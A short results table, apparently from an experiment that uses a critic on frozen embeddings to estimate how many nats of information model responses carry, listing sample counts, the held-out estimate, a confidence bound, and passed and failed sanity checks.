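| Representation | Frozen embedding of prompt and full response, plus length; yes-or-no critic with scores of −2.5 and 2.5 |
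| Sample counts | 40,000 prompts for training, 5,000 for validation, 10,000 for the test |
| Held-out value | 3.38 nats |
| Confidence bound | At least 1.06 nats with 95% confidence |
| Ceiling | ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats |
| Checks passed | Reference against reference: 0.01 nats. Best-of-16: 1.8 nats (true value 2.11). Planted sentence: 2.3 nats (true value 2.38). No fall as the order rose, and no higher value from length alone |
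| Checks failed | Pairs gave 1.6 times the single value instead of twice |
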